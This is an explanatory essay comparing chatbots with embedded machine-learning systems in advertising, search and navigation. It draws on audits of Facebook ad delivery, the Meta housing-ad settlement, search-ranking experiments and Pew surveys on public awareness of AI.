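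A single chatbot task can replace hours or months of work, which no single use of a click model or traffic forecast does. Pichai gives the example of a Google Chrome team that was on track to finish a two-year project in three months with the help of AI agents. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. She also cites more than 40 diagnoses of rare diseases that specialists at Boston Children's Hospital reached with AI-assisted research, and a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years.

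These cases are exceptional, and people ask for much less in a typical chat. In ATLAS, people tried to hand over a whole task in less than 10% of conversations about non-routine mental work. Most wanted a partial draft, a review, ideas or information. Friar's figure of 3.1 workdays also measures the agents' effort, not the value of what they produced, and it comes from a company with unusually easy access to AI.

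But ATLAS probably understates how much work people delegate. It excludes paid developer access and Google's coding tool Antigravity, where agents are most likely to carry out long tasks. Axios' *Google* (2026) notes that Anthropic's research found more automation. Message counts barely reflect long tasks, because an agent can work for hours on one instruction. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced 99.8% of weekly output tokens "across the company", which could mean OpenAI's staff or all its customers.

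A single use of a chatbot very likely matters more to the user than a single use of an embedded system. Chatbots have less of an advantage when the comparison includes everyone a decision affects. A yarn shop that falls from the first search result to the fifteenth may lose most of its online customers, even though each person who searched barely notices the change.

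## Outside tests of advertising, search and navigation systems

The owner of the yarn shop can look up where the shop ranks but cannot see how the ranking affects thousands of other shops. An audit, which is a test of a deployed system by people outside the company that runs it, can reveal patterns like this. Auditors change one thing, such as the picture in an advertisement, and compare the results across many users. They have learned a lot about advertising systems because anyone can buy an ad and the platform then reports who saw it.

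### Same audience, different ads

An advertiser chooses who is allowed to see an ad, and the platform decides which of those people see it. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested whether the platform's choice alone could skew the audience. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. In most of their tests, they ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that competition from other advertisers and the time of day would affect every ad equally.

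The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% men on average, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% women. Most of the difference came from the pictures. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender split reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

The researchers then made pictures 98% transparent, so that they looked like blank white squares to people but software could still read the image data. Among all American users, the invisible pictures with stereotypically male subjects reached audiences that were about 60% men, and those with stereotypically female subjects about 45%. The visible versions had similar results. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images.

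Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi-driver jobs. Audiences for housing ads ranged from 51% to over 72% Black, with little difference by gender.

Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience, so the researchers used voter records from North Carolina. They uploaded a list of white voters from one group of regions and Black voters from another, then inferred race from the region where Facebook showed the ad. They ran each housing ad a second time with the regions reversed, because people in one city might have been more interested in cheap houses.

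The audience for the same ad also changed with its budget, from over 55% men on a very low daily budget to under 45% on a high one, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. An employer could therefore reach mostly men just because its budget was very low.

A few viewers would not be enough to detect such a difference. Ali and colleagues used 99% confidence intervals, whose margin of error is roughly

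margin = 2.576 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of men and n is the number of people reached. With 20 people per ad and p at 0.55, the margin is 29 percentage points. It takes about 660 people per ad to bring it down to 5 points, where the intervals around 55% and 45% no longer overlap. A woman who never sees the lumber ad has a sample of one, and may not know that the ad exists. She could pick up a magazine aimed at men to see what it advertises, but she can't easily look at a man's Facebook feed.

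The researchers acknowledge that although their lumber ads went mostly to white men, other lumber ads might not. They also distinguish skew from discrimination, since showing cosmetics ads mostly to women is unlikely to break the law.

Facebook had already responded to a 2019 lawsuit from the US housing department by saying there was "no evidence" its delivery system created discrimination. In another case, it argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". After the paper came out, Facebook asked the researchers to label the racial shares in their charts as estimates, and they did.

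### Job ads and qualifications

A platform could defend the lumber result by arguing that more men have experience in the industry. American law lets employers prefer applicants with qualifications that a job really requires, so a skewed audience is not necessarily unlawful.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested that defence by pairing ads for jobs with similar requirements but different proportions of men and women. One pair advertised delivery driving jobs at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at the grocery service Instacart, where most are women. If a platform chose audiences by qualifications alone, the two ads should reach similar audiences. On Facebook, the audiences for such pairs differed significantly by gender. On LinkedIn, the researchers found no significant difference, although the test could have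 missed a small one.

Later audits covered other kinds of advertising. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) cites research in which ads for predatory colleges were more likely to reach Black users than white users. This work is slow because platforms give outsiders only totals for each ad, as *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) points out.

Corpus and Koenecke studied a real Google Search campaign in which an American state agency advertised a website with grants and advice for small businesses. The agency wanted half the audience to be women, but from April to November 2024 the ads consistently went more to users whom Google had labelled male. The data don't establish that Google's algorithm was the cause, because more men than women may have been searching for business advice.

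In early 2025, the researchers divided the campaign's budget between groups so that the agency could control how much it spent on each. Google assigns some users no gender, and advertisers can't target these people directly. Leaving them out would have excluded many people with little online history, who tend to be poorer. The researchers' design included them and reduced the skew at a lower cost than targeting only men and women.

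### The Meta settlement

The investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed in 2016 that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. On 21 June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta over its housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. The suit was the department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed, according to Reuters (2022).

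The changes to Meta's software mattered more than the fine. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta had to stop letting housing advertisers use targeting options directly related to protected characteristics such as race and sex. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct the delivery of housing ads. Meta chose to apply VRS to job and credit ads too.

VRS compares the people who saw an ad with those who could have seen it. Suppose that men and women in the target audience usually see equal numbers of ads on Meta's apps, but that 40% of the showings of a flat for rent go to men and 60% to women. The variance is half the sum of the two gaps:

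variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%

Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men to close the gap. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) shifts showings by raising or lowering the ad's bid in later auctions. A learned model determines the direction from the latest variance and an embedding of the user, without receiving the user's race or gender.

The settlement required that, of housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, 91.7% have a variance below 10% for gender and 81% have a variance below 10% for race. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checks the results, but Meta pays it and supplies the data.

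Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found several gaps in these terms. The variance counts showings rather than people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Meta can also choose which ads miss the target. If the 19% of ads allowed to miss the race target were the largest, they could account for about 79% of all showings. That estimate comes from political ads, and the researchers do not show that Meta has done this.

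They also tested VRS itself with 36 pairs of ads. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for a day. The ads in a pair were identical, except that the researchers labelled one as a housing ad to switch VRS on. They avoided real housing ads because Meta requires advertisers to label those.

In all 18 pairs used to measure race, the racial variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it fell below 5%. Part of this improvement comes from the method, because the researchers had to estimate the correct balance from the average audience of the VRS ads. Still, VRS gave ads for a hair product and for golf similar audiences, which would be unlikely if it had no effect.

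On average, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per 1,000 people reached. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw the ad less. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, calls this "leveling down" and argues that a fair system should rule it out.

VRS also worked much less well on the categories that Meta had added voluntarily. The researchers ran the hair-product ad under different labels:

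| Label on the ad | Share of the audience that was Black |
|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

This comparison used only one product and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a looser standard where the settlement did not bind it.

The same paper tried the simpler remedy of running a separate campaign for each group and dividing the budget between them. This reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. For housing ads, only Meta could do this, since it no longer lets advertisers target those ads by sex or race.

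Court oversight of the settlement was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Guidehouse's fifth report came out in October 2024, with an update that December. The department's page on the case lists no later reports, but that page and the department's page on Meta's compliance both give January 2025 as their last update. In a paper for a conference held the week oversight was due to end, Corpus and Koenecke still described VRS as operating. On 9 July, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, still listed Meta's limits on targeting for housing, job and financial ads. Those limits are separate from VRS, so it is unclear whether Meta has kept the correction since oversight ended.

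### "Why am I seeing this ad?"

Facebook offers users an explanation of why they are seeing an ad. In 2018, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested these explanations by buying ads and comparing the targeting they had chosen with what Facebook told the recipients. The explanations were incomplete and sometimes misleading, as Ali and colleagues summarise. They gave at most one of the attributes that the advertiser had selected, so a person targeted for their age, income and hobbies might learn about only one.

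Even a complete list of the advertiser's choices would not have explained the skew in the job ads. Ali and colleagues chose the same audience for the lumber and cashier ads, so the listed targeting criteria would be identical. People who were not shown an ad would also not see its list.

In February 2023, Meta added information about how people's activity feeds the machine-learning models that choose their ads. This addresses part of the problem, but users still can't compare their ads with other people's. Another group of researchers, also led by Venkatadri, bought ads aimed at particular attributes and used the text of each ad to tell recipients what Facebook had inferred about them.

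### Search results in a different order

Auditors who can't change Google's ranking for the public can still change the results a volunteer sees. In the mid-2000s, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues at Cornell University gave students questions to answer with Google and tracked their eyes as they read the results. Some students saw the results in the normal order. For others, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the first ten.

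Students still favoured the links near the top, even when the descriptions lower down were more relevant. They looked more carefully when the results were worse, but they found the right answer less often. The study was small, with 22 students in the part that changed the order of the results, and its subjects may have trusted Google more than other users did. Its lasting influence was on engineering, because it showed why search engines need to correct click data for a link's position.

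Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson applied the same idea to politics in *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015). They recruited 4,556 undecided voters for five experiments, three in a laboratory in San Diego, one online across the United States and one in India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, then spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine that offered 30 real web pages. Everyone in an experiment had the same pages, but the order varied between participants to favour one candidate, the other, or neither.

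In the online American experiment, the number of people who supported the favoured candidate rose by 37%, from every 100 before searching to 137 afterwards. About 9% of the participants who saw a biased ranking noticed the bias, compared with about 0.5% in India. In one of the San Diego experiments, no participants noticed the bias when the researchers hid it by putting a page that favoured the opponent in third place.

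This result is hard to apply to real elections. The American participants were judging candidates in an Australian election, about whom they knew almost nothing, and they had no other source of information. The effect was smaller in India, where participants were choosing between candidates in their own country's ongoing campaign. The experiments also measured what people said just after searching, not how they voted weeks later. They show what a biased ranking could do, but they don't show that any search engine has used one. Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, replied that the company had never re-ranked results to manipulate users' opinions.

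Epstein, Robertson and two other researchers repeated the experiment in 2017 with 3,600 people and got a shift of 39%. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced it to 22%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 14%. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the shift. Knowing about the bias therefore helped people resist it, but most had no reason to suspect it from a single page of results.

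### Navigation apps and side streets

Navigation is harder to audit because the effects of routing advice depend on how many drivers follow it. Google could test these effects on real roads when it changed its routing weights in ten cities, but outside researchers mostly have to use simulations.

A simple example shows why numbers matter. Suppose a main road always takes 15 minutes. A residential street takes 5 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 10 cars that use it:

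| Cars sent down the street | Minutes on the street | Minutes saved per car | Total minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 250 |
| 100 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

An app that sends each driver the fastest way will keep using the street until it takes 15 minutes, the same as the main road. By then, 100 cars are passing people's homes and nobody is saving any time. Drivers see two routes that take equally long, and they can't tell from the screen or the drive that they would have saved a total of 250 minutes if half the cars had stayed on the main road.

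Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024), which simulated city traffic with different shares of drivers following an app. As more drivers followed the app, they used fewer different routes, which concentrated traffic and emissions on fewer roads. The apps helped reduce total carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank or disappeared above a certain share, which depended on the city and the app.

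The simulation probably overstates how closely people follow an app, because drivers in Amap's own test left the recommended route on more than a third of trips. The researchers also had no access to the companies' data on how many drivers received the same route.

In January 2018, Leonia, a New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 side streets to non-residents at rush hour, blaming navigation apps for the traffic. Residents could see the extra cars, but they could not tell which drivers were following an app and which already knew the way.

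## Five explanations for why embedded systems are noticed less

Residents of Leonia noticed navigation apps because cars filled their streets, but most people never get such a reminder. There are five main explanations for why embedded systems attract less notice than chatbots. People may stop calling a technique AI once it works, stop noticing the tools they rely on, or know little about systems whose owners keep them secret. They may also see a mind in anything that converses. Or chatbots may be more capable, and so deserve the attention.

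These explanations address different kinds of ignorance. One driver may not realise that the arrival time in a navigation app is a prediction. Another may know that software predicts it, but not that the software learned from past trips. A third may know both and still call the software "the GPS" rather than AI. A survey that asks only whether people use AI would count all three as unaware.

### Working AI loses its name

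The historian Pamela McCorduck described the AI effect in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field. She wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics answered, "That's not thinking" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect*, 2016). She saw an "odd paradox" in how other fields absorbed AI's successes and left AI researchers with only the problems they had not yet solved. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, similarly observed that successful AI inventions tend to become separate disciplines. In 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that people often stop calling a technology AI once it is useful and common.

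One example from navigation is A*, a method that steers a route search towards the destination. It was a new AI technique in the 1960s. Packt's *Always one step ahead* says it is now "just a commonplace graph search algorithm", and quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's definition of intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet".

Click models fit the pattern less well, because there is little sign that the public ever called ad ranking AI in the first place. Many researchers also avoided the term during the "AI winters", when funding and confidence collapsed and "artificial intelligence" had a bad reputation. They described their work as something else, so a technique could miss out on the label before anyone knew whether it would succeed.

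People may also have a good reason not to call embedded systems AI. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the inner workings of clever machines "seem nothing like human mental processes", and suggests marvelling at how much they do "without any genuine intelligence". On this view, someone who won't call a click model AI is judging what intelligence requires. But if inner workings are the test, chatbots should fail it too, since language models learn by reducing the same kind of loss. Anyone who counts ChatGPT as AI but not a click model needs another reason, such as a difference in what the two can do.

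If relabelling is the main cause, most people should know that machine learning picks their advertisements and routes, but not call it AI. They should also call a technique AI less often as it spreads. ChatGPT fits this second prediction poorly, because it is in common use and people still treat it as the standard example of AI. A defender of the explanation could answer that ChatGPT makes too many mistakes to count as routine. But unless the defender says in advance how reliable or common a technique has to be before it loses the name, no evidence could count against the explanation.

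Companies have also started using the name "AI" again. Furze observed in 2023, in *What happens when Generative AI disappears into the woodwork?*, that Apple said "machine learning" when it had to and otherwise kept quiet about AI. A year later Apple announced features called Apple Intelligence. The label returned once it helped to sell phones, which suggests that success alone had not removed it.

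Despite this objection, the relabelling explanation still holds in a weaker form, because companies mostly apply the "AI" label to new features. Google puts the heading "AI Overview" above its written summaries but no similar heading above the links below, although learned models rank those too. Labelling a few features as AI may even make the rest of the page look like ordinary software.

### Infrastructure fades from view

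In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, an article about work at the Xerox research centre PARC, Weiser (1991) wrote, "The most profound technologies are those that disappear". He wanted computers to disappear too, and thought the cause was human psychology, not engineering. People stop being aware of anything they have learned well enough, so an adult takes in a street sign without noticing that they are reading.

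Weiser's other example is the electric motor. Around 1900, a typical factory had one engine that drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys. By 1991, the manual for a typical car listed 22 motors and 25 solenoids, which started the engine, cleaned the windscreen and locked the doors. Weiser wrote that drivers could notice each one "by paying careful attention", but that there would be no point.

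Using a click model is different from reading a sign or driving a car full of motors. Readers once had to concentrate on every letter, until practice made that unnecessary. The knitter never learned to operate the click model and could not detect it by staring at the results page. Habit can explain why the knitter no longer thinks about how to search, but the model was hidden from the start. Comparing new users of a navigation app with people who have used it for ten years could help separate habit from concealment. New users should be more aware of the predictions if habit is the cause, but if both groups are equally unaware, it probably isn't.

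Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, studied a computer system meant to link about 1,400 biologists who worked on a tiny worm. They listed eight properties of infrastructure, including that it sits inside other structures and that members of a group take it for granted while newcomers have to learn it. Another is that it becomes visible when it breaks, as when a server goes down or a bridge washes out.

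Yet Star and Ruhleder distrusted the image of infrastructure "sinking into the background", because the same system can be background for one person and a job for another. A cook uses the water supply to make dinner, while a plumber works on the pipes. In search, the knitter is like the cook, and the yarn shop owner, who keeps checking the shop's ranking, is closer to the plumber. On this account, advertisers, shop owners and Uber drivers should know more about embedded models than customers and passengers do, but a survey that reports only a national average would hide this difference.

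The idea that people notice infrastructure when it breaks down applies poorly to learned predictions, which can be wrong without stopping the service. When a model predicts a 1.5% click rate for an advertisement that gets 1%, the page still loads with an advertisement. Drivers who arrive five minutes later than predicted can blame the traffic. In *Now You See It (Now You Don't)*, Young questions more generally whether failure helps people understand infrastructure. A Google Maps outage would show drivers how much they depend on the app, but not that it estimates speeds from other people's phones.

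The anthropologist Brian Larkin (2013) calls the claim that infrastructure stays invisible until it breaks "a partial truth" and, as a general description, "flatly untenable". For example, people in one Mumbai slum knew their two water pipes by the names of the political parties that had supplied them, and President Suharto of Indonesia launched a satellite by pressing a jewel on a ceremonial dagger. Larkin advises asking who makes a system visible or invisible, and why.

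Meta publicises its GEM and Andromeda models to advertisers but does not mention them beside each advertisement on Instagram. Advertisers might spend more if they believe the models work, while people scrolling through Instagram have no similar decision to make. Meta's publicity therefore depends on what it gains from each audience, which a theory about tools fading from notice leaves out.

The infrastructure explanation also implies that people will notice chatbots less as companies build them into other products. Furze predicted this in 2023, drawing on Vincent Mosco's comparison of the internet to electrical wiring that vanished into the walls of houses. He expected language models to blend into familiar software and everyone except "a handful of dedicated reporters" and specialists to stop asking questions about them.

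Companies have built language models into search, as with AI Overviews. But ChatGPT is still a separate product that people visit on purpose, so it has not faded as Furze described. A better test would compare the same task in both forms. If the infrastructure explanation is right, people who read an AI Overview should be less aware of the language model than people who put the same question to AI Mode. Both names contain the word "AI", so researchers would have to remove it before drawing a conclusion.

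### Owners keep the workings secret

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale blames the systems' owners. *The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) has a chapter titled "The Hidden Logics of Search" and uses "black box" to mean both a recorder, like the one on an aircraft, and a system whose workings are a mystery. Advertising platforms fit both senses because they log what people do but do not show them how the log affects what they see.

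A review of *The Black Box Society* lists three forms of obscurity in the book. Actual secrecy includes passwords and locked buildings. Legal secrecy includes trade-secret law and contracts that forbid employees to talk. Deliberate obfuscation makes information hard to use even when people can get it, for instance by burying it in documents.

Companies have several reasons to prefer secrecy. Pasquale argues that self-serving conduct is "easy to hide in code protected by legal and real secrecy". Google gave a more defensible reason in its antitrust case when it argued that publishing its spam scores would help spammers. A company can have both motives, and an outsider who cannot inspect its system will struggle to tell them apart.

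The sociologist Jenna Burrell pointed out in 2016, in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, that ending secrecy would not make machine learning easy to understand. Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity:

| Source of opacity | Example | Would publication help? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate secrecy | Google withholds a page's spam score | Yes |
| Lack of technical training | Most people cannot read a model's code | Only people with the training |
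| The scale and workings of the model | A click model has billions of weights | Only partly, since even its engineers cannot follow them all |

Secrecy is probably not the main cause, since companies have described some of these systems openly. Google has published detailed accounts of its click model and its travel-time predictions, and Facebook released the code for DLRM. These publications reached engineers, but there is little sign that ordinary users know of them. Burrell's account explains why publishing code does not help most people, but not why they would miss a simple fact such as "this arrival time is a prediction", which needs no training to understand.

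This explanation doesn't fit chatbots well either. Their makers keep much of the training data secret, and nobody can follow all the weights of a large language model, yet a billion people know that ChatGPT exists. Secrecy limits what people can find out once they start asking, as the auditors of Facebook's job advertisements discovered, but people need some sign that a system exists before they ask about it.

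A narrower version of this explanation concerns only what companies show on the screen. If a short notice beside the results or the route makes people aware of a model, then leaving it out matters more than keeping the code secret. Researchers could compare people's awareness before and after February 2023, when Meta added information about machine learning to its "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanations. The result would be hard to interpret, though, because people see the explanation only if they open it, and those who do may already be suspicious.

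### Language suggests a mind

Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how people responded to ELIZA. In a passage that Ghosh and colleagues quote, he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit a program with understanding because it produces suitable words became known as the ELIZA effect.

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, without believing that the machine is a person. In one of the experiments they reviewed, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. They were being polite to the computer, although people generally deny that they would do this.

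Nass and Moon thought three cues probably lead people to apply social rules to computers: output in words, responses that depend on what the user did earlier, and a role that a person would normally fill. A chatbot has all three. A search page has plenty of words, but other people wrote most of them. The traditional voice in a navigation app does the job of a passenger with a map, but it cannot hold a conversation.

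This could be tested directly by keeping the model the same and changing only how it communicates. Google Maps already comes close to such a test, because drivers can either read the arrival time or ask Gemini for what is presumably the same estimate. If conversation makes the difference, drivers who ask should be more likely to attribute the estimate to AI than drivers who read it. However, drivers choose between the two rather than being assigned at random, so those who ask Gemini may have been more interested in AI to begin with. Laboratory experiments on human-like language avoid this problem.

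Conversation cannot be the whole explanation, because image generators became famous without it. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney attracted wide attention in 2022, months before ChatGPT. Their users described the pictures they wanted in ordinary language, but people also type ordinary language into search engines. Weizenbaum had seen something similar before ELIZA, when he wrote a program in 1961 that beat people at five-in-a-row and reflected on how players reacted to losing to a mechanical procedure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not converse either.

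People could watch the image generators and the game programs do things that people associate with intelligence. A click model runs before the page appears and leaves nothing that people would recognise as its product. Whether people notice a system may therefore depend as much on seeing it perform as on its use of language.

Talking is not always enough to hold people's attention, either. Apple's assistant Siri has answered spoken questions since 2011, but it has not become most people's idea of AI. Ghosh and colleagues note that earlier conversational programs quickly showed their limits, whereas current ones can sustain a long, coherent conversation. If so, how much attention a conversational program gets depends partly on how capable its model is.

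### Chatbots are more capable

The simplest explanation is that chatbots can do more than a model built for one task. Students have good reason to pay attention to ChatGPT because it can write their essays, and programmers because it may change their jobs. The ELIZA effect cannot explain this interest, because ELIZA could not write essays or software.

If capability explains the difference, attention should rise when models improve, even if people use them in the same way. OpenAI's history offers a rough test. OpenAI had offered GPT-3, an earlier language model, since 2020, mainly to programmers and businesses. ChatGPT ran on a later model from the same line, which finished training in early 2022. Public attention surged that November, when anyone could chat with it for free. The timing suggests that capability alone was not enough to draw attention. But OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to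 follow instructions and hold a dialogue, so the release changed the model, the price and the interface at the same time.

Google's ranking systems RankBrain and DeepRank use language models, but people who search don't see them at work and have no reason to connect them with ChatGPT. A defender of the capability explanation can fairly reply that these models do a narrow job inside search. Whether people notice a system would then depend on the range of things they can ask it to do, not on the technology inside it.

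People are also poor judges of which abilities are impressive. Minsky wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", such as recognising a face, and more aware of simple processes that go badly. A machine that recognises patterns may therefore seem less intelligent than one that writes an essay, whichever was harder to build.

The larger problem is that this explanation covers only why people notice chatbots, not why many people don't know that an arrival time is a learned prediction. People find aircraft more impressive than lifts, but they still know that a lift has a motor. A defender has to add another claim, most plausibly that learning about embedded systems takes effort and each decision these systems make matters too little to justify it.

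That reasoning fails for people who have more to lose. A shop owner who depends on search traffic, or a job-seeker who never sees a suitable vacancy, would gain a lot from understanding the system. If people respond sensibly to the stakes, they should know more than the average user. Star and Ruhleder's account also predicts this for the shop owner, so a survey showing that shop owners know more would support both explanations. Job-seekers are a better test, because they can have a lot at stake in an advertising system without ever working with one.

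Chatbots may get more attention because of their abilities, but that wouldn't make the attention proportionate to their effects. Embedded systems still reach more people, make more decisions and earn more money. Someone could reasonably find ChatGPT more interesting than an advertising auction and still know too little about the auction.

### The chatbot as a design choice

Ghosh and colleagues argue that companies chose to release capable models to the public as chatbots, and that this choice was not neutral. Earlier AI often came as specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and FourCastNet, which forecasts the weather. After ChatGPT's release, companies converged on general-purpose assistants that refer to themselves as "I". According to Ghosh and colleagues, money and talent then moved towards these assistants, which made the alternatives harder to develop.

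Ghosh and colleagues would prefer more tools with sliders, simulations and structured forms, which let people see how the output changes when they change the input. They also want AI that "sits quietly inside existing tools and workflows". If Weiser was right, people would notice such AI less than they notice chatbots now. A click model is already embedded in a search page this way, but Ghosh and colleagues want tools that people invoke deliberately and whose output they can inspect.

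Their argument is weaker on the harms of systems without a chat window. In a table of harms, they rate task-specific AI as largely free of threats to people's agency. That rating is plausible for AlphaFold, but it would poorly describe advertising delivery, where an algorithm can decide who sees a job ad.

The best reply to Ghosh and colleagues is that conversation suits a general-purpose model. A designer who adds a slider has to know in advance what people will want to adjust. Someone who wants to complain to a landlord, resize a knitting pattern and understand a blood test would need three specialised tools and would have to know that each existed. The same person can ask for help with all three in a chat window. Ghosh and colleagues object to the dominance of conversation, but they accept that it helps some disabled people, language learners and people who struggle with ordinary interfaces.

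The popularity of chatbots partly supports this reply. Ghosh and colleagues note that some workers use chatbots because their employers expect it, so the number of users is an imperfect measure of preference. The case for chat is also weaker when people browse a fixed set of options, as in Allu and Kagan's experiment with event listings.

The prominence of chatbots may well be why people now picture one when they hear "AI", but it may explain only part of the gap in awareness. Advertising, search and navigation had used machine learning for years before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. If people overlooked it then too, chatbots did not create the gap, though they may have widened it.

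## Surveys of whether people recognise AI in everyday services

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in the United States for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 3% named search engines and 2% social media. The question measured which kinds of AI people think of most readily, not whether they know that AI also ranks their search results and predicts their arrival times.

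### What comes to mind first

Respondents answered in their own words, and Pew sorted the answers into categories. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report these shares, among others:

| First type of AI named | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
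| Search engines | 3% |
| Virtual assistants | 2% |
| Social media | 2% |
| Telemarketing, robocalls and ads | 1% |
| Driverless cars | Under 0.5% |
| Other | 16% |
| No answer | 8% |

Pew has no category for navigation. Anyone who answered "maps" is probably among the 16% under "other", and there can't have been many of them, since Pew gave driverless cars their own category even though their share was under 0.5%.

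The small figures for search and advertising may still be too high. Someone who wrote "Google" could have meant the ranking of links, the AI Overview above them or the Gemini chatbot. Advertisements share a category with robocalls, so the 1% includes people who were thinking of robocalls.

Chatbots were clearly the most common answer, but at 29% they were well short of a majority. Adding the answers about images, videos, generative AI and large language models brings the total to 42%. This question comes before any that mention chatbots in Pew's published list, so the survey itself probably didn't prompt people to think of ChatGPT.

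People may name one example of AI first and still recognise others, just as someone asked to name a bird may say "robin" and still know that a penguin is one. Fewer than 1 in 200 of Pew's respondents named driverless cars, yet few people would deny that a driverless car uses AI. Only 2% named virtual assistants, but Jones (2025) reports in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* that most people in a 2024 Gallup survey recognised that Siri and Alexa use AI. The 3% figure for search engines is therefore weak evidence of how many people know that search uses AI.

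### How often people think they interact with AI

Since December 2022, Pew has also asked Americans for their impression of how often they interact with AI:

| Survey | At least several times a day | Less than several times a week |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 27% | 44% |
| February 2024 | 22% | 50% |
| August 2024 | 27% | 43% |
| June 2025 | 31% | 38% |
| February 2026 | 36% | 34% |

The rise since February 2024 is far larger than the margin of error, which was 1.6 percentage points in each of the last two surveys. Changes in wording could explain a little of the change. In 2025, for example, Pew opened a related question by explaining that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures (Pew Research Center, 2025). Pew's results list no such question for February 2024, when the share was lowest. But Pew also dropped the definition in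 2026, when the share was highest, so its absence can't explain much of the low share in 2024.

AI experts think people interact with AI far more often than people themselves report. *Artificial intelligence in daily life* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79% of the experts Pew surveyed believed people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day. In August 2024, 27% of adults said they did.

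The 27% is a share of the public, while the 79% is the share of experts who hold a particular opinion about the public, and none of those experts measured how often anyone used AI. The 52-point gap is therefore not the share of Americans who fail to recognise AI. If every expert believed that the typical American uses AI several times a day, the expert figure would be 100%, even if a third of Americans hardly used it.

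In the 2026 survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 16% of adults used a chatbot at least several times a day, while 36% said they interacted with AI that often. Even if every frequent chatbot user is among the 36%, about 20% of adults must have been counting AI other than chatbots. Some were probably thinking of written summaries in search results, and others of voice assistants or personalised feeds.

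### Pew's recognition quiz

Pew tested knowledge more directly in a quiz of 11,004 adults from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Each of the six questions offered four possible answers and a "not sure" option. In the question about health products, the right answer was a wearable tracker that analyses exercise and sleep, and the wrong ones were thermometers, home COVID-19 tests and pulse oximeters. Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* gives the results:

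| Use of AI | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fitness trackers | 68% |
| Customer service chatbots | 65% |
| Product recommendations | 64% |
| Cameras that recognise faces | 62% |
| Music playlists | 57% |
| Spam filters | 51% |

About 30% of people got all six right, and 31% got no more than two.

People taking the quiz recognised AI most often in fitness trackers, which do not converse. They recognised it in customer service chatbots about as often as in product recommendations, so the results do not show a simple divide between embedded and conversational AI. People had the most trouble with spam filters, which work by keeping messages out of sight.

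Guessing makes the scores look better than they are. A person who picks one of four answers at random will be right a quarter of the time. If everyone who didn't know about spam filters guessed, the share k who really did know satisfies

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 = 0.51

which gives k = 0.35. Some people chose "not sure" instead of guessing, so the true figure is probably somewhere between 35% and 51%. The same correction would lower the score for customer service chatbots from 65% to 53%. People could also have reached some answers by elimination, since a thermometer is an unlikely place to find AI.

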